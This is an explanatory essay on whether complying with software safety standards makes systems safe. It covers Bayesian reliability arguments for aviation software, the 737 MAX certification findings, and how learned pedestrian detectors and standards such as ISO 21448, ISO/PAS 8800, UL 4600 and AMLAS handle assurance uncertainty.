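|---|---|---|---|
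| 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.368 | 0.937 | 0.994 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | 0.900 | 0.990 |

If we are 99% confident that the software has no faults, we can be at least 99% confident that it will never fail, but if we are sure it has a fault, we should expect a failure long before the millionth flight.

In practice nobody knows q, but the worst case can be calculated. Suppose p is 0.9 and an aircraft type has completed 1,000 flights without a software failure. The most troublesome fault would cause a failure about once in 3,800 flights, because it could easily have caused none so far but would probably cause one in the next 9,000. Even allowing for the possibility of such a fault, the probability of no failure in those 9,000 flights is about 0.93.

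Flight tests before certification might amount to only 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of one type may make 100 million to a billion flights over their lifetime. Rushby and colleagues suggest that certification only needs to justify confidence in the first six months or so, when few of the aircraft are in service. If those months pass without failure, that experience supports a prediction for the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. They contend that this is the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in industries like aviation.

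p is difficult to estimate. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a certain group of objectives would ever fail because of the flaws those objectives address. They also propose counting how many such systems have been in use without failing that way. They acknowledge that both approaches have weaknesses. The survey would express the presumption as a number without testing it, and the count has the same problems as the safety record.

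The formula also assumes that flights are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that this kind of assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic. If the tests resemble one another, software may be very likely to pass many of them even though its probability of failure is undesirably high. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they find that a system that has never failed can sometimes deserve less confidence than one that has failed a few times. A perfect run may be a sign that the tests keep repeating the same easy case.

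A failure removes the guarantee that p provides, because software that has failed in the relevant way isn't fault-free. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) extends the worst-case method to software that has failed. If assessors specify too little about their prior beliefs, the method treats any failure as extremely strong evidence that the software is almost completely unreliable. If they divide the possible failure probabilities into at least three ranges and specify their beliefs in more detail, confidence can grow again as the software runs without further failures. Those more detailed beliefs also need a justification, which a certificate of compliance doesn't provide.

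### Static analysis of certified code

The closest thing to a direct test came from Britain's Ministry of Defence when it was buying the Lockheed C-130J Hercules, a military transport aircraft with many safety-critical software systems. The ministry decided to have a third party assess the software in detail using static code analysis, which examines code rigorously without running it (Granville and Harrison, 1998).

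German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, reports results from military avionics with 3,000 to 300,000 lines of code, including flight control, engine control and anti-skid brakes. Daniels attributes these results to the C-130J, though German doesn't tie them to one aircraft. Analysts compared code developed to Levels A and B of DO-178B and found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies, German's term for flaws found by static analysis. They also found surprising amounts of dead code at both levels. The more demanding test coverage at Level A had evidently not removed these flaws.

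The programming language seemed to matter much more. Code in SPARK, a restricted version of Ada designed to be easier to verify, averaged 4 anomalies per thousand lines. Ordinary Ada averaged 25, and the averages for C ranged from 26 to 167. About 1% of all the anomalies had implications for safety.

Praxis Critical Systems' *SPARK*, a brochure about the C-130J, reports that analysts found "significant, safety-critical errors" in code that had already been certified to Level A. It also reports that SPARK code had a tenth of the error rate of Ada code, which had a tenth of the rate of C code. Like German, it reports no significant difference between Levels A and B. However, Praxis sold SPARK tools, and German's averages put Ada's error rate at about six times SPARK's.

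These results don't show that DO-178B is ineffective. German gives neither the number of systems at each level nor the statistical test behind the comparison. If developers used different languages at the two levels, that could have hidden a real difference. Levels A and B are also similar. By Rushby and colleagues' count, DO-178C has 71 objectives for Level A and 69 for Level B, against 26 for Level D, so comparing A with D would be much more informative. A comparison with similar software that followed no standard would be better still. Anomalies in the code also don't necessarily cause failures, let alone accidents.

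The results do make it hard to believe that p is close to 1 for large systems. At the average rate for SPARK, a 3,000-line program would have 12 anomalies and a 300,000-line program would have 1,200. If 1% of anomalies have safety implications, the small program has about a one in nine chance of containing at least one of these, while the large program should contain about a dozen. This calculation underestimates p, because many such anomalies couldn't cause a catastrophe. But it suggests that p falls as programs grow, even if developers meet the same objectives.

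### Experiments that researchers have proposed

Daniels suggests taking existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, and verifying it to different levels. One team would work to Level D. Another would work to Level C and then do the extra work for Levels B and A. Researchers could then compare the defects found with the effort spent, which German's data don't allow. The experiment would test only verification, though, because the software's developers would not have followed DO-178B when writing the code.

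McDermid proposes testing whether higher integrity levels reduce uncertainty more than lower ones. For each level, researchers would list the reasons why software that met the requirements might still be unsafe, then count how many of them the level's measures address. Experts could do this on paper before anyone tried it with students or company data. McDermid suspects that some standards, such as the European railway software standard EN 50128, would fail. If a standard failed, its levels would not do what people use them for, but passing wouldn't prove that the standard prevents accidents.

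The main alternative to prescriptive standards, a safety argument that doesn't rely on compliance, also has little evidence behind it. In *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, Holloway and Johnson (2014) propose testing whether regulators can judge the strength of such an argument. They are almost certain that aviation regulators can assess compliance with current standards, but one hypothesis they want to test is that the same regulators lack the knowledge to evaluate arguments. They see almost no chance of recruiting enough regulators for a statistically significant result. Studies that need companies' defect records face a similar obstacle, because companies are reluctant to release them, partly because competitors or litigants might use them.

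### The Boeing 737 MAX

Where experiments are lacking, accident investigations can at least show how a compliance process handles a complicated design. To show the FAA that the 737 MAX complied, Boeing presented each change, and the areas it affected, separately against individual regulations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that several risk and failure analyses also mostly covered single changes and subsystems rather than the whole aircraft. Some Boeing engineers described their work in terms of meeting individual requirements, without necessarily understanding the safety reasons behind them.

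Under the rules for modified aircraft, Boeing had to examine each change and the areas affected by it. MCAS was a change, but the system that senses the angle of attack was the same as on the previous 737 and wasn't affected by MCAS, so the rules didn't require Boeing to examine it. However, the sensors did affect MCAS, and both crashes appear to have involved an interaction between the two. Members of the panel recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change".

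Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and extended it to low speeds during flight tests, in Revision D of the software's requirements. The panel saw no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C, although the certified aircraft used Revision E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the earlier analysis therefore needed no update.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond correctly to an erroneous activation within four seconds, during which MCAS would move the horizontal stabiliser by only a little over one degree. It concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to trim each time. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction to expect. The panel found no studies that supported the guidance, and several that recorded much longer response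 times. The sensor failure that triggered MCAS could also have other effects in the cockpit that distracted the crew, and Boeing's analysis took too little account of them. The panel thought that the aircraft alone may be complicated rather than complex, but that the aircraft and its crew together form a complex system, in which small causes can have very large effects.

The case is an imperfect test of the presumption, because it isn't clear that the aircraft fully complied. The panel found the documents too fragmented to assess this easily, and asked the FAA to review compliance with three regulations. Boeing had chosen to follow ARP4754A, an industry guideline on aircraft development, but did not perform an integrated safety assessment of MCAS, which the panel thought it should have done using the guideline. Oversight was also weak. The responsible FAA office had 45 staff, and it delegated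 much of the work to a Boeing organisation with about 1,500. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the panel found Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators. The panel believed that more FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. A defender of the standards could reasonably conclude that people should have followed and enforced them better.

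That defence doesn't work for the angle-of-attack sensors, because the panel determined that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for modified aircraft, and this process directed attention away from the sensors. The panel's findings don't show how often compliance misses something important, since it examined one aircraft because it had crashed. To find out whether approving changes item by item makes accidents more likely, researchers would have to look for the same gaps in aircraft that have flown safely for years.

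## Why the presumption weakens for systems with learned components

The argument behind DO-178C depends on people writing down what the software must do, refining that description step by step and checking the code against it. A camera-based pedestrian detector in an automated car doesn't fit this pattern. Its developers collect street images in which annotators have marked the pedestrians, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network's numerical weights until its output mostly matches the marks. No programmer writes a rule for recognising a person, and a reviewer who reads the weights learns almost nothing about what the detector will do.

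### From complexity to doubt

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* traces doubt about the safety of such a component back to complexity in three places.

| Where the complexity lies | In the pedestrian detector | What it makes uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and task | People appear in endless combinations of clothing, posture, light and surroundings. | Which inputs will occur, and the right output for each |
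| Observations | Cameras have limited resolution and some noise, and annotators make mistakes. | How well the data represent the street |
| Model | The network has a very large number of weights. | How it will respond to a new image |

The detector has a specification insufficiency if its developers haven't defined safe behaviour for every situation they could reasonably anticipate, and a performance insufficiency if the network responds badly to an image it should handle. Either insufficiency leads to assurance uncertainty, because developers who can't fully state the requirements or predict the network's behaviour can't be sure that their safety argument is complete and valid.

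Learning theory offers guarantees about how well a trained model will perform on new inputs. These guarantees assume that the training examples are independent and numerous enough, and that new inputs come from the same distribution. These conditions often fail in practice. For example, successive video frames from one drive are far from independent, and a car trained on Spanish streets will encounter different light and clothing in Norway.

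A weakness can stay hidden for a long time. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) separates the steps between a weakness and the harm it causes. Suppose the training images include few people with umbrellas, so the network is poor at recognising a person whose head and shoulders are hidden. This does no harm until somebody with an umbrella crosses in front of the car, which is the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns a hidden weakness into hazardous behaviour. The network then fails to detect the person. Later processing may still correct the error, for example by inferring that a pedestrian detected a moment ago must still be there. If it doesn't, the car fails to brake, even though no component has broken and all the code has run as written.

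### Why nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

Burton points out that the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" would have to specify the distance at which the detector must work, how much of the person may be out of view, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. Engineers can choose numbers for these, but they would also have to state which characteristics make something a pedestrian, which they can't do with a number. The definition should presumably include a person in a wheelchair, a child in a cardboard robot costume and a worker climbing out of a manhole, but exclude a life-size photograph on the side of a bus.

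The semantic gap is the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what they explicitly specify. It is wide here because an image is a set of pixel values, and a pedestrian is not a property of any pixel or any fixed arrangement of them. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes the pedestrian as an emergent phenomenon relative to the image, which is the strict sense of complexity from the first section. Human drivers don't need a definition of a pedestrian because they know what people are and how people behave near roads. When the car makes the decision instead, that knowledge no longer fills the gaps in the specification.

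Engineers can narrow the gap by requiring the car to detect every obstacle, human or not. This avoids having to define a pedestrian, but it discards useful information. A good driver slows down for a child standing on the kerb, who isn't yet an obstacle, but not for a litter bin in the same place. Engineers would also have to decide which objects, such as a drifting plastic bag, don't justify emergency braking.

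### The 4+1 principles applied to a learned detector

The 4+1 principles behind software safety standards still describe what a developer of the detector should achieve, but each becomes harder to satisfy.

**Requirements that address the hazards.** Hitting a pedestrian is an obvious hazard, but the situations in which it could happen are hard to list. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW developed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The system works only in motorway traffic jams, but even for a product of this kind, they know of no method guaranteed to find every hazardous scenario. They also point out that ISO 26262 assumes the description of the intended function is safe and considers only deviations from it. If the description doesn't say that the car should slow down for potholes, the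 standard's analysis will not cover them.

When training data replace much of the detailed specification, it is harder to show that refining a requirement has preserved its intent. To turn "detect pedestrians" into something a computer can use, developers choose and label images. They can record which images serve which requirement, but as with the landing conditions of the Airbus at Warsaw, a correct record doesn't show that the requirement's meaning has been preserved. If annotators consistently leave out people sitting on the ground, the network will learn that such people are not pedestrians, and tests on images labelled by the same annotators won't reveal the error.

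Learned components make it harder to show that software satisfies its requirements. For example, a car might have to locate any pedestrian within 50 metres with an error of at most one metre. According to Werling and colleagues, no current perception system can do this with certainty, and intensive testing will always find violations. Under ISO 26262, developers are expected to resolve every error they identify. They can retrain the network on the images it got wrong, but the retrained network may make new mistakes. Structural coverage doesn't help much either, because a typical network performs the same arithmetic on every image, so a single test can run nearly every statement in the code.

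Hazardous behaviour that the design creates is harder to find in learned components. Engineers could trace the fault in the Boeing 777 incident near Perth to a restart that cleared a record, but they usually cannot trace a missed pedestrian to particular weights in a network. Developers can add a monitor that rejects unfamiliar images, but building it requires defining which images are familiar, and testing it requires examples of rare events. The network's confidence score is not a reliable substitute, because developers need separate evidence that, for example, about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct.

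Safety standards use integrity levels to match confidence to risk, which works only if engineers know which extra work reduces doubt. In 2023 the industry had not agreed on which methods were sufficient for evaluating a learned function in a safety-critical setting. ISO/PAS 8800, the guidance for AI in road vehicles, recommends the same methods at every integrity level.

An assessor could still confirm that a developer has carried out every activity a standard prescribes. But more of the argument now depends on warrants and assumptions the assessor doesn't check, such as the belief that the chosen images represent the street.

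### The safety contract and the assurance gap

Since nobody can state the correct output for every image, engineers set limits on the detector's behaviour instead. Burton writes these limits as a safety contract. Let I be the set of all possible inputs and M(i) be the model's output for input i. A(i) is true if the input meets the assumptions about operating conditions, and G(i, M(i)) is true if the output meets the guarantee.

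**For every i in I: if A(i), then G(i, M(i))**

For the pedestrian detector, A could require daylight or street lighting, a clean lens and a speed below 60 km/h. G could require the output to locate, to the nearest metre, every pedestrian within 50 metres.

A real detector will break this contract for some inputs. How much that matters depends on how often they occur. Let P(i) be the probability of input i in the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the car is designed to operate. The detector is acceptably safe if:

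**(sum of P(i) where A and G both hold) ÷ (sum of P(i) where A holds) ≥ AC**

The left side is the probability that the detector meets its guarantee, given that the assumptions hold. AC, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest probability engineers will tolerate.

Nobody knows P(i) for something as varied as city traffic. Developers therefore take a sample of inputs and calculate an estimated failure rate:

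**λ_est = (test inputs where A holds and G fails) ÷ (test inputs where A holds)**

The developers accept the detector if 1 − λ_est is at least AC. This formula counts every test input equally, so it gives the right answer only if the test set contains each kind of input in the same proportion as the car will meet it. The **assurance gap** is the difference between λ_est and the failure rate in operation. The developers do not know its size when they decide whether to release the car, because they do not know the operational rate.

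Even with a perfect sample, developers often can't check G directly, so they measure properties they believe are related to it, such as robustness to sensor noise. The belief that good results on these properties imply G is a warrant. If it is wrong, the detector can do well on every measurement and still fail to meet its guarantee.

The gap can arise with only two classes of input. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in daylight and 3% in the dark. Its developer tests it on 10,000 encounters and requires an overall miss rate of at most 0.5%.

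| | Share in daylight | Share in the dark | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 90% | 10% | 0.39% |
| Northern city in winter | 60% | 40% | 1.26% |

The detector passes the test with 39 misses. In the northern city it misses pedestrians more than three times as often, although the network hasn't changed and would still miss 39 pedestrians on the same test. If w is the share of encounters in the dark, the miss rate is 0.1% + 2.9% × w, so the detector fails the criterion when w exceeds about 14%.

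A developer who knows that darkness matters can measure the two rates separately and weight them for each city. Dong, Huang and colleagues extend this approach in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). They estimate the probability that a learned classifier misclassifies a random input by combining the operational profile, which describes how the system will be used, with evidence about how well the classifier handles small variations of an input. They knew of only two other recent studies that explicitly considered the operational profile when testing learned components. But weighting can't correct for differences nobody has noticed. If the test set has no category for people with umbrellas, the developer can't calculate how much higher the miss rate will be in a rainy city.

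### Why more testing does not close the gap

Developers could drive the whole car on public roads, where inputs occur in their natural proportions. Suppose they need to show that it averages at least m = 3.85 million kilometres between collisions. If collisions happen independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of having none in d kilometres is:

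**P(no collisions) = e^(−d/m)**

To claim 95% confidence, the developers need to drive so far that a car with an average of exactly m would have only a 5% chance of a clean run. Setting e^(−d/m) to 0.05 gives d/m = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. They therefore need about 11.5 million kilometres without a collision. (The 3 billion failure-free hours for aircraft software in the previous section came from the same factor.)

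The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Collisions are independent, and their average rate stays constant.
- The roads, weather and traffic in the test match those that customers will meet.
- The software and sensors don't change during the test or afterwards.
- No safety driver prevents a collision that the car would otherwise have had.

A single collision would raise the required distance to about 18.3 million kilometres. Many good cars would also fail the test. A car that averages 7.7 million kilometres between collisions, twice the required average, has only a 22% chance of completing 11.5 million kilometres without one.

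The distances are far longer for fatal accidents. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, notes that human drivers may cause fewer than one fatality per 100 million kilometres. Developers would need to drive an automated car 300 million kilometres without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does as well. A hundred cars each driving 100,000 kilometres a year would take 30 years. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, adds that each new version of the system requires a large amount of new data, and developers of learned systems may want to release a new version every few weeks.

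For aircraft software, Rushby and colleagues' theory avoids similar numbers by relying on p, the probability that the software has no serious faults. For a pedestrian detector, p is close to zero, because its developers already know that it misses some pedestrians. Confidence therefore has to come from showing that failures are rare enough, which again requires the 11.5 million kilometres.

Engineers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from less driving. Each method replaces some of the missing data with an assumption.

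### Narrowing the operating conditions

The simplest option is to restrict the system to a less complex environment. BMW's system operates only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, where pedestrians are rare and the car usually has another vehicle to follow. In Werling and colleagues' simplified version of the system, the driver must also take over in rain, before construction sites and when the jam clears. They recommend removing a function, such as automatic lane changes, if it seems to require an unrealistically low failure rate from the sensors.

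In the safety contract, this makes A stricter, so G has to hold for fewer inputs. The safety argument then needs to show that the car operates only where A holds. If the system is not allowed to drive in rain, it has to recognise rain, possibly with another learned component. Conditions also change over time. A detector that handled every common kind of road user in 2015 could have been out of date a few years later, when electric scooters spread through many cities.

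A narrower domain can also make the target stricter. BMW's approach requires the system to cause fewer injuries than human drivers would in the same conditions. If human drivers injure fewer people per hour in traffic jams than on other roads, a system that drives only in traffic jams has to meet a lower injury rate.

### Extrapolating from near-misses

Cars come close to colliding much more often than they collide, so near-misses could provide evidence sooner. Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that uses observed extremes to estimate the frequency of larger ones. Åsljung explains it with a sea wall that has to last 100 years, although its designers have sea-level records for only ten. They can keep only the measurements above a high threshold u and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them. The probability that the sea rises above a higher level x is then:

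**P(X > x) = P(X > u) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)**

Here σ sets the scale of the values above the threshold, and ξ determines how quickly larger values become rarer.

For a car, the equivalent of sea level is a measure of danger such as the brake threat number, which is the braking needed to avoid a collision divided by the braking available. At a value of 1, braking can only just prevent the collision. Engineers record how often the car exceeds a lower value and extrapolate to estimate how often it would reach 1.

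The result can depend heavily on the fit. Suppose a car exceeds 0.5 a hundred times in 250,000 kilometres, and σ is 0.05. If ξ is 0, which makes the curve exponential, the car should reach 1 about once in 55 million kilometres. If ξ is 0.1, it should do so about once in 2.6 million kilometres. The car easily meets the target of 3.85 million with the first value of ξ but misses it with the second, although the number of near-misses is the same. Engineers can calculate confidence intervals for this uncertainty, but they are valid only if near-misses and collisions come from the same distribution.

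There is some evidence that the method works. Åsljung's *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* applied it to a field test of 250,000 kilometres with human drivers, about 2% of the distance in the Poisson calculation, and got reasonable estimates compared with statistics on rear-end crashes. Fitting only the most extreme events made the drivers look significantly better than average, which Åsljung attributes to their being trained test drivers. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) has since used field data from Volvo cars to estimate the mean time between failures, with confidence intervals.

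Other results are less encouraging. Åsljung and Fredriksson (2017), in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, found that the choice of danger measure significantly affected the conclusions. In later simulations of vehicles cutting in, Åsljung found that a measure that predicted the vehicles' movements counted four times as many failures as one calculated afterwards from what happened. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* used extreme value statistics to look for bias in a large study of ordinary driving and found a severe discrepancy involving rear-end near-crashes.

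The method is especially doubtful for missed pedestrians. A human driver who brakes late for a car ahead will probably have many close calls before a collision. A detector may easily detect almost every pedestrian and then miss one completely, so the collision isn't preceded by a series of close calls. If the car passes close to somebody it hasn't detected, its own sensors may also record no danger. Åsljung's studies cover only collisions with other vehicles, and he stresses that the measure has to register every kind of near-failure.

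### Redundant channels

Engineers can also reduce the amount of data they need by designing the car so that one mistake isn't enough to cause a collision. Werling and colleagues give a simplified example in which a camera, a radar and a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) each have their own detection channel, and the car brakes if at least two channels detect a pedestrian. This "two-out-of-three" vote also prevents a single false detection from causing an emergency stop.

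Suppose the channels miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively in 1,000 representative encounters. The engineers don't conclude that the first channel is perfect. After allowing for the limited data, they estimate the three probabilities of a miss as p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. If misses are independent, the probability that at least two channels miss the same pedestrian is:

**p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000**

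To get the same estimate by testing the car as a whole, the engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure. The design reduces the data they need by a factor of about 100.

Almost all of this saving depends on the channels failing independently. Suppose a shared cause, such as a person crouching behind a crash barrier, makes two channels miss together in one encounter in 10,000. The car's probability of failure then rises to about 11 in 100,000, ten times the estimate. A sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such case, so the test would probably not reveal the problem.

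Because the sensors work on different physical principles, Werling and colleagues assume independence, but only as a first approximation, and their full framework analyses dependent performance separately. They also train the channels on separate data sets, which should remove some shared weaknesses, though fewer if the annotators of all three sets follow the same instructions about what to mark. The semantic gap is a possible common cause of failure, because a kind of pedestrian that nobody thought of may be missing from every data set.

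### Modelling causes

Engineers can get more out of data if they understand what causes a failure. Burton suggests investigating individual failures to find the gap in the training data or the design that produced them, then adding tests aimed at that gap. A developer who discovers that umbrellas cause missed detections can collect images of people with umbrellas instead of driving until enough of them appear.

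Engineers can also model how the environment leads to harm. For brief scenarios, Werling and colleagues calculate the rate of injury as:

**injury rate = scenario rate × P(hazardous behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)**

Each probability depends on the events before it. In one example, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane about once every 50 hours. If the car doesn't react, it will certainly collide, with an assumed 10% chance that the collision is fatal. To keep deaths from this scenario below one per billion hours, the car may fail to react at most once in 2 million such encounters. Nobody could test that directly, but engineers can estimate the other factors from fleet data and accident statistics, then use redundancy to reach the required failure probability. BMW's framework eventually replaces these simple multiplications with a simulation of the system and its surroundings.

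Errors arise when the factors share a cause but engineers estimate them from separate data. Suppose a tenth of encounters happen in heavy spray, which makes both a missed detection and a serious injury ten times as likely. Multiplying the two average probabilities understates the risk by a factor of three, because misses are more common in the same encounters where serious injury is more likely. Werling and colleagues recommend cautious estimates or smaller sub-scenarios when such a common variable exists, but this relies on someone recognising the variable.

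*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a more ambitious version of this approach. Developers would build a world model that describes the system's environment, state the safety requirements in terms of that model, and use a verifier to produce a quantitative guarantee that the system meets them. Some of the proposed world models are themselves learned, which would add a second learned component to the argument. The paper acknowledges that a model's assumptions may hold only part of the time. For example, a guarantee based on a model that omits umbrellas may not hold on a street where pedestrians carry them.

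One response is to check the assumptions while the system operates. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends that a world model pass its predictions and unresolved assumptions to a separate safety filter, which can change or reject an action. If current evidence doesn't support an assumption, the system could gather more information or decline to act. This makes sense for a car that can slow down when its view is blocked. It works less well when a mistake looks like good evidence, such as when the network confidently misses a person in a clear image.

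### Simple learned functions and end-to-end driving

A safety argument can still be convincing when a system has a learned component. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a 2021 case in which researchers, including the paper's lead author, produced what they considered a convincing and comprehensive argument for a simple learned function. They used learning vector quantization, which classifies an input by comparing it with a limited set of learned prototypes, and they could determine the relevant properties of the model and its environment with high certainty.

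A method of this kind is much easier to analyse than a deep network. If an input is 2 units from the nearest prototype of the right class and 6 units from the nearest prototype of any other class, no change smaller than 2 units can alter the answer, because the first distance stays below 4 and the second stays above 4. An engineer can prove this without testing every variation. The proof is useful only if those distances correspond to real differences between inputs, which is plausible for a few physical measurements but not for the pixels of a street scene.

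*Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* treats the complexity of the task, the data and the model as continuous scales. Where a component falls on these scales matters more than whether it is learned. The presumption that compliance leads to safety may therefore be reasonable for a small learned controller with a few well-understood inputs but weak for a pedestrian detector in a city.

End-to-end driving systems are harder to specify and test than pedestrian detectors. A single network turns camera images into steering and braking commands, and may have no separate output that identifies pedestrians. Instead of defining what counts as a pedestrian, engineers have to define acceptable driving, including when to slow down for somebody who might step into the road. Developers can test a detector by running it on recorded images and comparing its output with the labels. But a driving decision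 changes what the camera records next, so testing an end-to-end system requires a realistic simulator or a real road.

Engineers also lose much of the reduction in testing that redundancy allows, because a single network has no independent channels whose failure rates they could measure and combine. Developers can train the network to output pedestrian detections as well as steering commands, but they would then need to show that its driving depends on those detections.

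They could instead let the network drive under the supervision of simpler systems. In BMW's example, a "comfort channel" handles normal driving, and the three sensor channels trigger emergency braking only if it doesn't respond sufficiently. An end-to-end network could replace the comfort channel without having to be safe on its own. The safety argument would then depend on the supervising channels, which need to detect people reliably and early enough to stop the car.

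## What standards written for AI and automated driving ask for

Committees have written new standards to cover what ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 leave out. Several of the new standards require developers to write down the warrants and assumptions that DO-178C leaves unstated. This is an improvement, because an assessor can dispute a warrant that is written down. But a committee can't know in advance which argument will be convincing for a particular car or machine, so it can only require an argument that covers certain topics and has a certain form. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, conclude that complying with such guidance "can hardly guarantee" a sufficiently strong safety argument.

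### ISO 21448

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, while ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when a car is working as designed, such as a detector missing people with umbrellas. Under ISO 21448, developers sort the scenarios the car could meet into four groups.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to them |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | An adult crosses in daylight, and the detector works. | Someone crosses in a costume nobody thought of, and the detector happens to work. |
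| **Hazardous** | Someone crosses behind an umbrella, and the detector often misses them. | Someone crosses in a way nobody thought of, and the detector misses them. |

Developers use analysis and testing to look for triggering conditions, which turns unknown scenarios into known ones. They improve the design or restrict the operating conditions to reduce the risk from known hazards. Before release, they have to argue that the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable.

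To do this they choose an acceptance criterion and a validation target, the evidence that would show they have met the criterion. In the driving example from the previous section, the criterion was one collision in 3.85 million kilometres, and the target was 11.5 million kilometres without a collision.

ISO 21448 doesn't set either number, and developers can't use it to determine when they have found enough of the unknown hazards. Statistics can help a little. Suppose engineers record 1,000 triggering events during test drives, and 40 of them are each the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, a method for judging how much a sample has missed, puts the chance that the next event will be of a new kind at about 40 in 1,000, or 4%. But this estimate applies only to the kinds of roads the engineers drove on and the events they noticed.

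A developer could carry out every activity in ISO 21448 with a lenient acceptance criterion, easy test routes and a short list of triggering conditions. A good assessor would object, but would have to rely on their own judgement, because the standard sets no threshold that the developer has failed to meet.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. According to Wolny and colleagues, the safety case is its core concept, and the document describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues point out in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (2026) that it also includes a skeleton argument.

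Development under ISO/PAS 8800 goes in cycles. Engineers derive the component's requirements from those for the whole car, collect data, train the network and test it. They trace its mistakes to gaps in the data or design, as Burton suggests, and correct those gaps. They then update the safety case with the new evidence and repeat the process until the argument is strong enough.

The cycles suit learned components, but they can make the evidence misleading. Suppose engineers train 20 versions of a detector, each with a true miss rate of 0.5% of pedestrians, and test them all on the same 10,000 encounters. Each version should miss about 50 pedestrians, but by chance the best of the 20 will miss only about 37 if the versions make unrelated errors. If the engineers choose that version and report its score, the reported miss rate will be about a quarter lower than the true one. They can avoid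 this by keeping a separate set of encounters for a final test. The engineers should explain in the safety case how they did so, and someone has to judge whether the explanation is good enough.

ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing and validating a whole car that drives itself in some conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. Covering the whole car matters because a safety case for a detector doesn't show that the car will brake in time. But the guidance has to suit both a traffic-jam system and a driverless taxi, so developers still need to justify their choices for their own product.

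### UL 4600

UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product. It lists topics the case has to address and pitfalls to avoid, but doesn't prescribe a design or a test the product must pass. Developers can use their compliance with ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 as one piece of evidence in the case, which is better than using it as a substitute for the argument.

Wolny and colleagues describe the aim of UL 4600 as ensuring that a safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. These qualities make an argument easier to check, but they don't make it true. For example, a developer could address rain by claiming that it doesn't affect the detector and citing a test in which engineers sprayed water on the camera. This claim has evidence and a place in the structure, but the test had no umbrellas in it. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment, and whether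 anyone notices the umbrellas depends heavily on the assessor. (A later section covers how independent assessors really are.)

### AMLAS

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, starts from the argument and works out what developers should do to support it. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain its six stages using a detector for road signs:

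1. **Scope:** identify the car's safety requirements that depend on the detector, and the surroundings in which it will work.
2. **Requirements:** translate these into requirements for the learned component, such as the distance at which it must recognise a stop sign.
3. **Data:** specify the data for training and testing, and justify them as a substitute for a detailed specification.
4. **Training:** justify the choice of model and the way it learns from the data.
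5. **Verification:** show that the model meets its requirements on inputs that weren't in the training data.
6. **Deployment:** show that the component still satisfies the car's safety requirements once it is installed.

Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a GSN diagram with blanks for the details of the system. Developers fill in the blanks as they work, so they build the safety case alongside the component. If verification shows that the component performs poorly in fog, for example, they may have to go back and change the requirements or collect more data.

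AMLAS's scoping stage keeps the argument focused on safety instead of accuracy. For example, a detector could read a sign perfectly but misjudge its position, making the car stop on a motorway for a sign that applies only to exiting vehicles. Like DO-178C, though, AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements from a separate process and can't correct them if they are wrong. It is also meant mainly for components that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before release.

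Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous. A developer could fill in every blank of a pattern without asking whether its reasoning suits the product. Wolny and colleagues report a deeper criticism by Kläs and others, who had problems applying AMLAS. AMLAS breaks a claim of sufficient safety down into claims such as "the training data are of sufficient quality" and "the model is sufficiently correct". But how good the data need to be depends on the model, and how correct the model needs to be depends on the rest of the system. Assessors therefore can't check each claim separately and add up the results, although the tree structure suggests they can.

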